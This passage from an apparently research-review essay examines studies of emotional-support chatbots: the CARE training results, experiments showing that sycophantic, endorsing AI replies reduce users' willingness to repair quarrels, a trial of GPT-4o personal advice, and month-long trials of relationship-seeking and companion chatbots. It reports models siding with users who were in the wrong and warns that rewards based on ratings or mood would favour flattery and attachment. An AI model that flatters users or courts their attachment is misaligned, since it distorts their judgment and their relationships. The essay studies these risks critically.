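The models also seem to have learned more than validation from CARE. They used more reappraisal, and the MICA version asked more questions. On EQBench3, a test of emotional intelligence, overall scores rose while warmth scores fell below MICA's with all three judges. A model that had only learned to sound kinder would presumably have scored higher on warmth.

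It is unknown whether CARE also taught the models to give more endorsement. None of its three dimensions penalizes a reply for taking sides, and its scheme for sorting support strategies puts affirmation and solidarity under affective empathy. An easy way to check would be to score the trained models' replies with Chi and colleagues' rubric. A further step would be to penalize endorsement in the reward.

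The three main tests all rely on simulated users, role-play or judge models, so they can't show that CARE helps anyone. Huang and colleagues also ran one small test with people, in which fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology read conversations and chose among unlabelled replies from three models. Leaving out ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%. This makes it unlikely that the gains appear only when language models do the judging. But like Chi and colleagues' lay readers, the annotators were choosing replies for someone else, and they gave an overall preference without checking for endorsement.

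## What people do after the conversation

A transcript doesn't show what someone did after the conversation, such as whether a man went to his sister's party. Two large studies came closer to measuring this. In one, researchers asked people right after a chat about a quarrel whether they intended to apologise. In the other, researchers asked people two to three weeks later whether they had followed a chatbot's advice and how they were doing.

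In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. (This is a different team from the Cheng and colleagues who built MultiESC.) They use "sycophancy" to cover agreement, flattery and validation, but their experiments mainly varied endorsement.

### How often chatbots approve

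The team first measured how often 11 models approve of users' actions. They calculated

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

Reddit users and professional columnists answered 3,027 requests for advice, and 39% of the answers that took a clear position approved. The models' average approval rate was 48 percentage points higher. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

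The formula leaves out replies that took no explicit position. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, these made up 57 to 86% of each model's replies to the requests for advice. The difference between models and humans mostly remained when the team counted them too. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

The models rarely said outright that the user was right. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

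### Opposite verdicts in the same polite tone

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. In one dispute, the poster announced their wife's pregnancy to their family at Christmas, at the home of a brother whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. Each participant read a single reply. Some read an agreeing reply, which said they were not in the wrong and had handled things as cautiously as they could, while others read a disagreeing reply, which said they were in the wrong and should have waited for a better moment. Participants didn't know that the Reddit community had blamed the poster in all four disputes.

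In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Each had experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to regard the user's conduct as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They told both versions to stay polite and empathic, to acknowledge feelings where appropriate, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

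Both versions could therefore offer emotional validation. The agreeing version endorsed users about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when given the same conversations without special instructions, so it wasn't unusually flattering.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated statements that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so it wouldn't happen again. Cheng and colleagues averaged these three ratings into one score for willingness to repair. Participants then rated the quality of the replies, their trust in whoever had written them, and how likely they were to come back with similar questions.

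### Better ratings, less willingness to repair

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the agreeing reply than with the disagreeing one, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. All scales run from 1 to 7 except trust, which runs from 0 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author also varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
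|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
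| Likely to return | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In all three experiments, people preferred the reply that left them less willing to make up. The effects were smallest in the live chats, probably because people already had a firm view of their own quarrel. The confidence intervals imply that the live chats lowered willingness to make up by about a quarter of a standard deviation and raised quality ratings by about a third of one.

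These shifts are modest. Judging by the regressions in the preprint, average willingness to repair in the live chats was about 4.7 with the disagreeing version and 4.2 with the agreeing one, so the typical person still leaned slightly towards making up. The disagreeing version also got about 5.3 out of 7 for quality, although it had just told people they had behaved badly. But small, consistent differences are enough for training, and a company that used any of the bottom four ratings as a reward would reward the agreeing version more.

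These experiments came closest to measuring behaviour when they had participants in the imagined disputes write a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% apologised or admitted fault after reading the disagreeing reply, compared with 50% after the agreeing one. However, nobody sent these messages, and the researchers had asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encourages people to repeat the verdict they have just read.

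Another exploratory analysis suggests how agreement might reduce repair. In the live chats, the agreeing version mentioned the other person less often than the disagreeing version did. It raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disagreeing version did so much more often. For the man whose sister cancelled, this would mean a ten-minute conversation in which nobody considers why she cancelled.

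### Tone and trust

One experiment also tested whether a friendly tone changes the effect. Half the participants read replies written like messages from a close friend, with openings like "Hey there", and the rest read neutral ones. The friendly tone made no detectable difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

A friendly tone may have affected the ratings. The figures in the table's first column are for neutral replies. Adding the preprint's interaction terms shows that in friendly replies, the advantage of agreeing falls from 0.61 to about zero for trust in integrity, from 0.83 to 0.26 for returning, and from 0.64 to 0.22 for quality. These estimates are imprecise, and the change for quality could be due to chance. People also still preferred agreement in the live chats, where both versions were supposed to be empathic.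 Even so, a chatbot that disagrees kindly may lose less user satisfaction than the main results suggest.

In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written every reply. Participants who were told it was an AI trusted it less and rated the reply as worse, but the reply's agreement with them affected their willingness to repair just as much.

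Agreement had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This is a problem because participants in the live chats called the agreeing version "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disagreeing one. If the man treats "she clearly has no respect for your time" as an outside opinion, it will probably influence him more than the same words from a friend he knows to be loyal.

### Intentions, acts and unnecessary apologies

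Cheng and colleagues did not contact participants again, so it is unknown whether anyone apologised or whether the other person accepted the apology. Someone may give a high rating to "I should apologise" and never do so, or leave a chat feeling justified and then ring the other person the next morning after cooling down.

The study also had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chat. The difference between the two versions could therefore arise because agreement made people less willing to repair the relationship, because disagreement made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain the lack of a neutral chatbot by saying that people often took neutral replies as approval. That is plausible, but the study still leaves out the reply that matters most here, one that comforts the man and asks why his sister cancelled. He might be as willing to repair the relationship after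 that reply as after hearing that he was wrong, and he might like the reply better.

Repair isn't always the right outcome either. For a woman whose partner hits her, being less willing to apologise would be an improvement. For the live chats, the researchers chose disputes in which a reasonable person could take either side, then assigned the chatbot's verdict at random. Some people who were told they had done nothing wrong were therefore probably told the truth, and some who were told they were in the wrong may have become willing to make an apology they didn't owe.

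A supporter that only validated people would score badly on willingness to repair, which counts in the measure's favour. But a chatbot that blamed every user would probably score very well. To use the score sensibly, researchers need a separate judgement of who was at fault. The Reddit community's verdict provided one for the imagined disputes, but there was none for the real quarrels.

### The exchange in *Science*

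Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University replied to the paper in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect and describes sycophancy as a predictable result of training on what users prefer. But Meng objects to the human answers that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison, arguing that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people also flatter one another (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

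Cheng and colleagues agree in their response to Meng that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They chose people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline, and they got similar results with crowdworkers. They leave open whether friends and relatives would agree with users more or less than strangers do.

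Meng's objection matters for the claim that models approve more than humans, because the man's best friend might well call his sister selfish too. It matters much less for the experiments, which compare one reply with another. If friends also agree too readily, their agreement may be just as harmful, since participants were just as affected when they thought a person had written the reply.

Meng also warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathic and less useful, and the ratings in the table support this concern. In the passages Simanaitis quotes, Cheng and colleagues agree that researchers should separate the effects of emotional validation from other factors, and they point to the experiment on tone. That experiment gives only partial evidence, since a reply can include "Hey there" without acknowledging anyone's feelings. The live chats are better evidence, because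 both versions had instructions to be empathic.

The journal published the paper alongside a commentary by Perry, *In defense of social friction* (2026). In Stanford's account, Cheng similarly argues that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people and that this friction can be productive. The experiments give some support to the first claim. Judging whether the friction would have helped these participants would require looking at their relationships months later.

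### Advice from GPT-4o, two to three weeks later

The second study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), did include a follow-up. The study, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, involved 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Most of them discussed a health, work or relationship problem of their choice with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The control group, about one participant in nine, discussed a hobby or interest with GPT-4o for the same length of time.

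The advice chatbot had eight versions, one for each combination of three choices: whether the researchers added instructions based on good practice in therapy, whether they asked for concrete or general advice, and whether they gave the model personal information. This information included the participant's age and other demographic details, their questionnaire answers, and what they had written about the problem. A second model screened every reply and blocked potentially harmful ones. Without it, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one such reply.

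Participants filled in the wellbeing questionnaires before the chat and straight after it, and about 95% of them returned to do so again two to three weeks later. By then, 75.6% of the advice group reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. The rate was 77.7% when the chatbot had personal information and 73.6% when it didn't. Neither of the other two choices made a reliable difference.

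Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between how much was at stake and whether people followed the advice. They measured the stakes by having a model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice was. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. These are correlations, and the study recorded only what people said they had done. But together with Cheng and colleagues' results, they suggest that a chatbot's assessment of a quarrel could easily affect what happens next.

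### Wellbeing after the chat and at follow-up

Luettgau and colleagues combined about ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score covering depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, life satisfaction, social life, feelings about work and current mood. One unit is roughly one standard deviation across people. The table compares changes in the score from before the chat, with 95% intervals in brackets.

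| Comparison | Straight after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice compared with hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice compared with hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed advice or didn't, advice group | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed advice or didn't, hobby group | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

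People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, wellbeing in both groups was back to roughly where it had started, with no detectable difference between them. Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, but the reduction they report (−0.09) is relative to the hobby group. Elsewhere they say the hobby chats gave people a temporary boost, and at one point they say the same of both kinds of chat. So the advice group may have felt worse than before, or may just have missed out on a boost.

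Personalisation had a small lasting effect. At follow-up, people whose chatbot knew about them scored 0.05 higher than people whose chatbot didn't (interval 0.01 to 0.08). This only brought them level with the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think it more likely that personal information offset the negative effect of dwelling on a problem than that it made people better off.

The results were similar when the researchers looked for harm to individuals. Between 6 and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short scales for depression or anxiety. The rate was much the same in every group, including the hobby group, which suggests that the advice didn't cause the worsening.

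The follow-up result is precise enough to make an average benefit over hobby talk of more than 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. But the score combines 90 questions, and people's answers were very stable over time, with correlations of at least 0.89. A man who made up with his sister might be much happier about her while his sleep, job and general mood stayed the same, and his combined score might barely change. The trial also had no group without a conversation, so it can't show whether both conversations helped a little or neither did.

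### A mood reward would have favoured hobbies

If a company had used the change in wellbeing at the end of these chats as a reward, the hobby conversations would have scored higher. A model trained this way could learn to steer the man away from talking about his sister and towards talking about his fishing trips. He would leave in a better mood, but without having decided anything about the party.

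Avoiding painful subjects might do no harm to people like the average participant, whose problem was not very serious. The two groups were equally well at follow-up, and a pleasant distraction is sometimes what a worried person needs. But the wellbeing score didn't record whether people had solved the problem they brought. The researchers also assigned topics at random rather than testing a chatbot that changes the subject, which might annoy someone who wanted to talk about a quarrel. The trial shows a small incentive to avoid painful subjects, but training would still have to produce a way of avoiding them that users accept.

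### Following advice is not evidence of benefit

In the last two rows of the table, people who followed the advice did better than people who didn't. But people who followed suggestions about their hobbies gained at least as much, so the benefit can't come specifically from help with a personal problem. A company could present the difference as proof that the advice worked, and the hobby group's result is the best reason to doubt that claim.

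The timing also gives reason to doubt that following the advice caused the improvement. Those who later reported following it had already improved more by the end of the chat, before they could have acted on it. They may have been more motivated or hopeful to begin with, or more inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Luettgau and colleagues raise similar explanations and warn against treating the link as causal.

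Participants also answered "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Those who had followed the advice scored about one point higher out of five, and again the gap was nearly the same in both groups (1.00 for advice and 0.98 for hobbies). This outcome was measured weeks later, but it has the same weakness as the satisfaction ratings in the Melbourne debriefing trial, since people may have felt better by then anyway.

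A supporter that only validated could score well on advice-following by recommending whatever the person already planned to do. If the man stayed home after the chatbot agreed he should skip the party, he could truthfully report that he had followed its advice. The trial has mixed evidence on how common this is. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests they weren't just looking for permission. The chatbot's overall sycophancy score didn't predict whether people followed its advice, but in an exploratory analysis they followed it more often when the chatbot flattered them or seemed to seek their approval.

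It is still worth recording whether people follow a chatbot's advice, because this shows how much influence the chatbot has and so how much its mistakes could matter. To learn whether the influence is good, researchers would need to know what the advice was, whether the person would have done the same thing anyway, and how it turned out for everyone involved. In a quarrel, that includes the other person, whom neither study contacted. Researchers can also learn little from a single 20-minute chat about people who return every evening. The Institute examined something closer to that pattern in a separate month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI.

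## A month with relationship-seeking AI

In that trial, researchers from the Institute and the University of Oxford had people talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and varied how hard it tried to befriend them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, call a model relationship-seeking if it jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own, confides in the user and acts as if it cares about them. Such a model might tell the man whose sister cancelled that it knows how it feels to be let down, and that it had looked forward to hearing from him. A relationship-avoiding model would discuss the visit formally and would not claim to have feelings.

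### How the researchers set the dose

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained one more list of numbers, called a steering vector, and added it to the activations at the 31st layer:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

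They trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted it until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding one more likely.

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 0.5 they add half the vector, and at −1 they subtract all of it. The trial used five values from −1 to 1, so Kirk and colleagues could plot each outcome against λ. Comparing just one friendly and one formal chatbot would have missed any peak in between. In a pilot study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

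Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to stop being so friendly. When simulated users did this, models following written instructions became about four points less relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Steered models, tested at slightly higher steering strengths than in the trial, hardly changed.

The vector changes sycophancy as well as friendliness. On a sycophancy test, the model's score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The warmer versions in the trial therefore probably agreed with people more, and the results can't separate the appeal of warmth from the appeal of agreement.

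### Who talked to it, and about what

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults from a site for paid research participants, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes a day, up to 20 times, and 1,820 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose and a type of topic. Some chose from 25 emotional and personal topics, while the others debated UK policy with a model instructed to argue for each proposal.

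Half of the versions tested also had a memory made up of summaries of earlier chats. Most people noticed it, but it had no detectable effect on how much they liked the model or on their wellbeing.

Another 1,506 people from the same site had a single session with the model, and 1,303 of them filled in a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty, so differences between the two studies are weaker evidence than differences between doses.

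### Liking and wanting

People usually want what they like, but wanting and liking can each occur without the other. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain regions that drive the pursuit of rewards. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips at a sweet taste. Robinson and Berridge argue that in addiction, by contrast, repeated use of a drug makes some people want it more and more without liking it more.

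Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this in chatbot users. To measure liking, they had participants rate the model after every conversation on 0 to 100 scales from "boring" to "engaging" and from "dislike" to "like". Participants also rated how helpful it was. The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The Friday survey also covered reliance, meaning whether they had used what the model told them and wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. At the start and end of the month, they rated how likely they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future.

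Sadness is an odd measure of wanting. Robinson and Berridge class distress when a drug is unavailable as withdrawal, which they distinguish from wanting and don't regard as the main problem in addiction. Wanting can also be unconscious. In one experiment they describe, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose so low that they believed it was a placebo, and they insisted they had no preference for that button. A questionnaire would not have detected this wanting. The question about future companionship comes closer to measuring wanting, but it measures only a conscious wish.

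### The advantage in early ratings

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (all positive doses) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (all negative doses). By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Averaged over the month, the relationship-seeking versions scored 7.4 points higher on engagingness and 5.4 points higher on likeability. Helpfulness ratings did not differ detectably (a gap of 0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3).

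Kirk and colleagues attribute the decline both to habituation, meaning that people enjoyed the friendliness less as they got used to it, and to people warming to the formal model. Engagingness fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so each change accounts for about half of the narrowing between them. People may have come to appreciate the formal model's plainness, or may just have got used to it.

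Ratings peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because a chatbot that claims a life of its own seems false. Kirk and colleagues also used a judge model to score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.28. Companies may have reached this level by training on what users prefer, but the scores don't establish the cause.

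### Do early ratings overestimate later approval?

Kirk and colleagues infer from these results that the short-term preferences used to train models systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their data support this for engagingness, where the advantage measured in the first session was nearly three times as large as the one that remained after a month.

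But people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging throughout, including in the twentieth session. Reinforcement learning that compares replies within a group depends mainly on how the replies rank, as in the earlier example of the two replies to the man. With noisy ratings, the model would learn more slowly from a 4-point advantage than from an 11-point one, but in the same direction. So collecting ratings later would not be enough to stop a company from training its model to seek relationships.

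The order of the conversation topics did change. In the first session, people found emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones. The difference then shifted towards politics by 0.22 points per session, which implies that political conversations were about 1.6 points more engaging by the end. Emotional topics also began with a 3.9-point advantage in likeability, which had almost disappeared by the end. Over the month, people found emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones, and the helpfulness of emotional conversations declined over time. This may be because a person's own troubles stay much the same from day to day, while political conversations can move on to a new subject.

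The trial also differs from ordinary training more than Kirk and colleagues' wording suggests. Their participants rated a whole conversation with one model, while companies often ask people to choose between two replies to the same message. Participants were also paid to come back. Outside a study, people who found the formal version dull in the first week would probably stop using it before they had time to warm to it, a problem Kirk and colleagues acknowledge.

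### Attachment over the month

People who talked to a relationship-seeking version felt more attached to it. On average, their separation distress was 6.0 points higher, and they felt 10.3 points more understood. They relied on the model slightly more, by 2.7 points. Their wish for future AI companionship was also 5.8 points higher, after adjusting for their initial answers. Among people who had only one conversation, how relationship-seeking the model was had no detectable effect on that wish a month later.

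Emotional topics affected reliance more than friendliness did. People who discussed them relied on the model 8.6 points more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some of this gap is expected given the questions, since someone with a family quarrel has more reason to act on a chatbot's advice than someone debating environmental rules. Emotional topics also raised the wish for future companionship by 7.4 points but had no detectable effect on separation distress.

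The evidence that attachment grew while liking faded is weaker than the evidence that attachment differed between versions. Separation distress rose for every version, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model and their paid daily task. It rose faster with relationship-seeking versions, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and separation distress had gone up or down. Distress rose while liking fell in 23.4% of participants, a pattern the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. However, distress rose in 68.2% of participants overall and liking fell in 42.5%, so about 29% would show both if the two were unrelated. Liking and distress therefore tended to move in the same direction, and some of the 23.4% probably reflects noise in a few weekly ratings.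 Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. The researchers estimate that for every 20 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern.

To check the questionnaires against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the model for no extra pay. About 44% did, compared with 28% in the single-session study. Those who said goodbye had reported far more separation distress (65.6 against 35.9). But people were about equally likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Many said goodbye to the most formal version, possibly because they were curious about how it would respond.

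### Mood and month-end wellbeing

Only the people who discussed emotional topics rated their mood before and after each chat. Those who used relationship-seeking versions felt an average of 2.9 points more positive afterwards than those who used relationship-avoiding versions. Mood after the relationship-seeking chats declined slightly over the month, but anyone judging by mood would still have seen the average advantage as a success.

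At the beginning and end, all participants filled in four established questionnaires: the PHQ-GAD-4 for depression and anxiety, the WHO-5 for general wellbeing, the UCLA-8 for loneliness and the Lubben-6 for social connections. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into an emotional health score, which mainly reflected depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and a social health score, which mainly reflected loneliness and social connections.

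| Difference at the end of the month | Standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health, relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Social health, relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | +0.05 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| Emotional health, emotional compared with political topics | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.02 |

Given the first two rows, a month of friendliness is unlikely to have had a sizeable average benefit or harm. But these rows compare chatbots with each other, and the trial didn't randomly assign anyone to go without a chatbot. The closest substitute is the single-session study. People who debated politics for a month ended with slightly better emotional health than people who had only one session, while people who discussed emotional topics ended with about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest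 that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something better.

The difference in the third row could also be a temporary effect of the last conversation. Participants answered the final questionnaires on the last day, after that day's conversation, so many had just spent several minutes on a personal problem. In the Institute's trial of GPT-4o's advice, a gap of the same size appeared straight after the chat but was gone by the follow-up. Nobody surveyed these participants again, so it is unknown whether this difference also faded.

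A smaller trial did include a group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' loneliness, social health or relationships.

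### When attachment is harmless

Separation distress alone is not a sign of harm, since people also miss friends who are good for them. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), an account of a review of 12 studies, lists it as only one of four features of attachment in classic psychological theory. The others are wanting to be near someone, turning to them when upset and feeling secure enough with them to explore the world. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance becomes a disorder only if the person loses control of the habit, neglects other parts of life or continues despite real harm. Kirk and colleagues' weekly questions covered none of those problems and were narrower than the dependence scales that OpenAI and MIT used with ChatGPT users.

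Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. They are concerned because participants felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, particularly with relationship-seeking versions, and had no better wellbeing despite their attachment. That is a good reason to doubt that the attachment helped them much, though a month may be too short for a benefit to appear.

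Attachment can also make people vulnerable to a company's decisions. In Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), the business researcher Julian De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security. But his team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major updates to Replika and ChatGPT, and found that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Reddit posters are probably more enthusiastic than most users, but their reaction suggests that separation distress outside a trial can be much stronger than mild sadness.

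Because the trial assigned people's use, it may understate both the benefits and the harms of using a chatbot by choice. Ten minutes a day may be too little to displace friends or sleep, and people who choose a chatbot because they are lonely may get more from it, or come to need it more, than people who are paid to talk to it. Heavy AI users reported more separation distress, by 11.4 points, whichever version they talked to. A trial of this size would probably also miss a serious harm that affects one user in several thousand. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companion use to lower wellbeing over longer periods, though without random assignment.

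### What each measure would have selected

If a company had used these measures as rewards, they would have favoured different models and different conversations:

| Reward | Friendliness it would favour | Topics it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness, session one | Relationship-seeking, by 11 points | Emotional, by 2.6 points |
| Engagingness, session twenty | Relationship-seeking, by 4 points | Political, by about 1.6 points |
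| Helpfulness, whole month | Neither | Political, by 4.3 points |
| Mood after the chat, whole month | Relationship-seeking, by 2.9 points | Not measured |
| Emotional health, month end | Neither | Political, by 0.09 standard deviations |

Sycophancy rose with the dose, so a moderately friendly supporter that only validates would probably score well on engagingness and mood. Its friendliness would not improve its scores on helpfulness or the month-end questionnaires. Kirk and colleagues did not vary agreement separately, so it is unknown whether constant agreement would lower those scores.

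The month-end scores would also be a poor reward on their own. Each score takes a month to collect and reflects everything else that happened to the person in that time. Since friendliness made no detectable difference, a company training on these scores would mostly reward chance differences between participants. Like the mood reward in the advice trial, a reward that favours political debate could also teach a model to avoid personal troubles.

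## Loneliness and dependence among ChatGPT and companion-app users

Kirk and colleagues set the length of their participants' daily chats. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit. They randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so the trial is much better evidence about the effects of type than of amount.

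### The four questionnaires

A companion report, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, lists the four outcomes that the trial measured:

| Outcome | What the questions cover | A typical question, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling left out or alone | How often do you feel that you lack companionship? |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | How many friends could you talk to about private matters? |
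| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot, and distress without it | Do you feel restless or anxious when you can't use it? |
| Problematic use | Loss of control, and harm to daily life | Do you find it hard to limit your time on it? |

The examples for dependence and problematic use come from a similar questionnaire in *Unpacking AI Chatbot Dependency*, which counts both as "dependency". It is useful to separate them because a person can have one without the other. A programmer who can't stop asking ChatGPT for help with code may get no comfort from it, while someone who chats for only ten minutes every night may be miserable when the service is down. Loneliness and socialising can also diverge, because loneliness is a feeling and socialising is closer to a count of people. The man who quarrelled with his sister has as many relatives as before, but he may feel lonelier.

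### Voice, text and topic

Fang and colleagues assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also asked people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they wanted, which made nine groups. In the latest version of the paper, from October 2025, they report no significant effects of these conditions.

The abstract of the first version, from March 2025, instead reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness compared with text chatbots, though the advantage shrank with heavy use. A year later, 404 Media still quoted that version in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Phang and colleagues, who describe the same trial, also write that voice was associated with better wellbeing after they adjusted for time spent.

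That adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because people chose how long to talk after they knew which chatbot they had. If the voice is fun, all sorts of people might talk to it for 20 minutes a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Among 20-minute users, the voice group would be less lonely than the text group even if neither chatbot affected loneliness.

All nine groups in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether using it made people more or less lonely than not using it.

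### Heavy use and reverse causation

At the end of the month, people who had chosen to use ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, reported more problematic use, and socialised less, whichever version they had. This correlation is the trial's best-known result.

The chatbot could have caused the loneliness, for example by taking up evenings that people would have spent with friends. But the loneliness could also have caused the use (reverse causation). For example, a woman's closest friend might move abroad in the second week of the trial. Lonelier and with empty evenings, she starts talking to ChatGPT for half an hour a night. She ends the trial as a heavy user with a high loneliness score, though the chatbot didn't make her lonely. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start wouldn't help, because her friend hadn't left yet.

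Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to talk for either five or forty minutes a day. They would have to make sure that people kept to their assigned time.

### Signs of reliance in real ChatGPT conversations

Phang and colleagues also studied everyday use of ChatGPT. They compared about 6,000 of the heaviest users of its Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of other voice users. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day joined the heavy group and stayed in it for the rest of the study.

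To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations. A language model sorted more than 3 million of them using 25 yes-or-no questions. Five broad questions concerned the whole conversation, such as whether the user seemed lonely or possibly dependent on the chatbot for emotional support. The other 20 were narrower, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name, and the model answered them only if it had answered yes to a related broad question.

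Heavy users' conversations generally showed more of these signs. Most conversations were neutral or about a task, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all users could therefore stay flat while a few people became very attached, so companies have good reason to look at their heaviest users separately.

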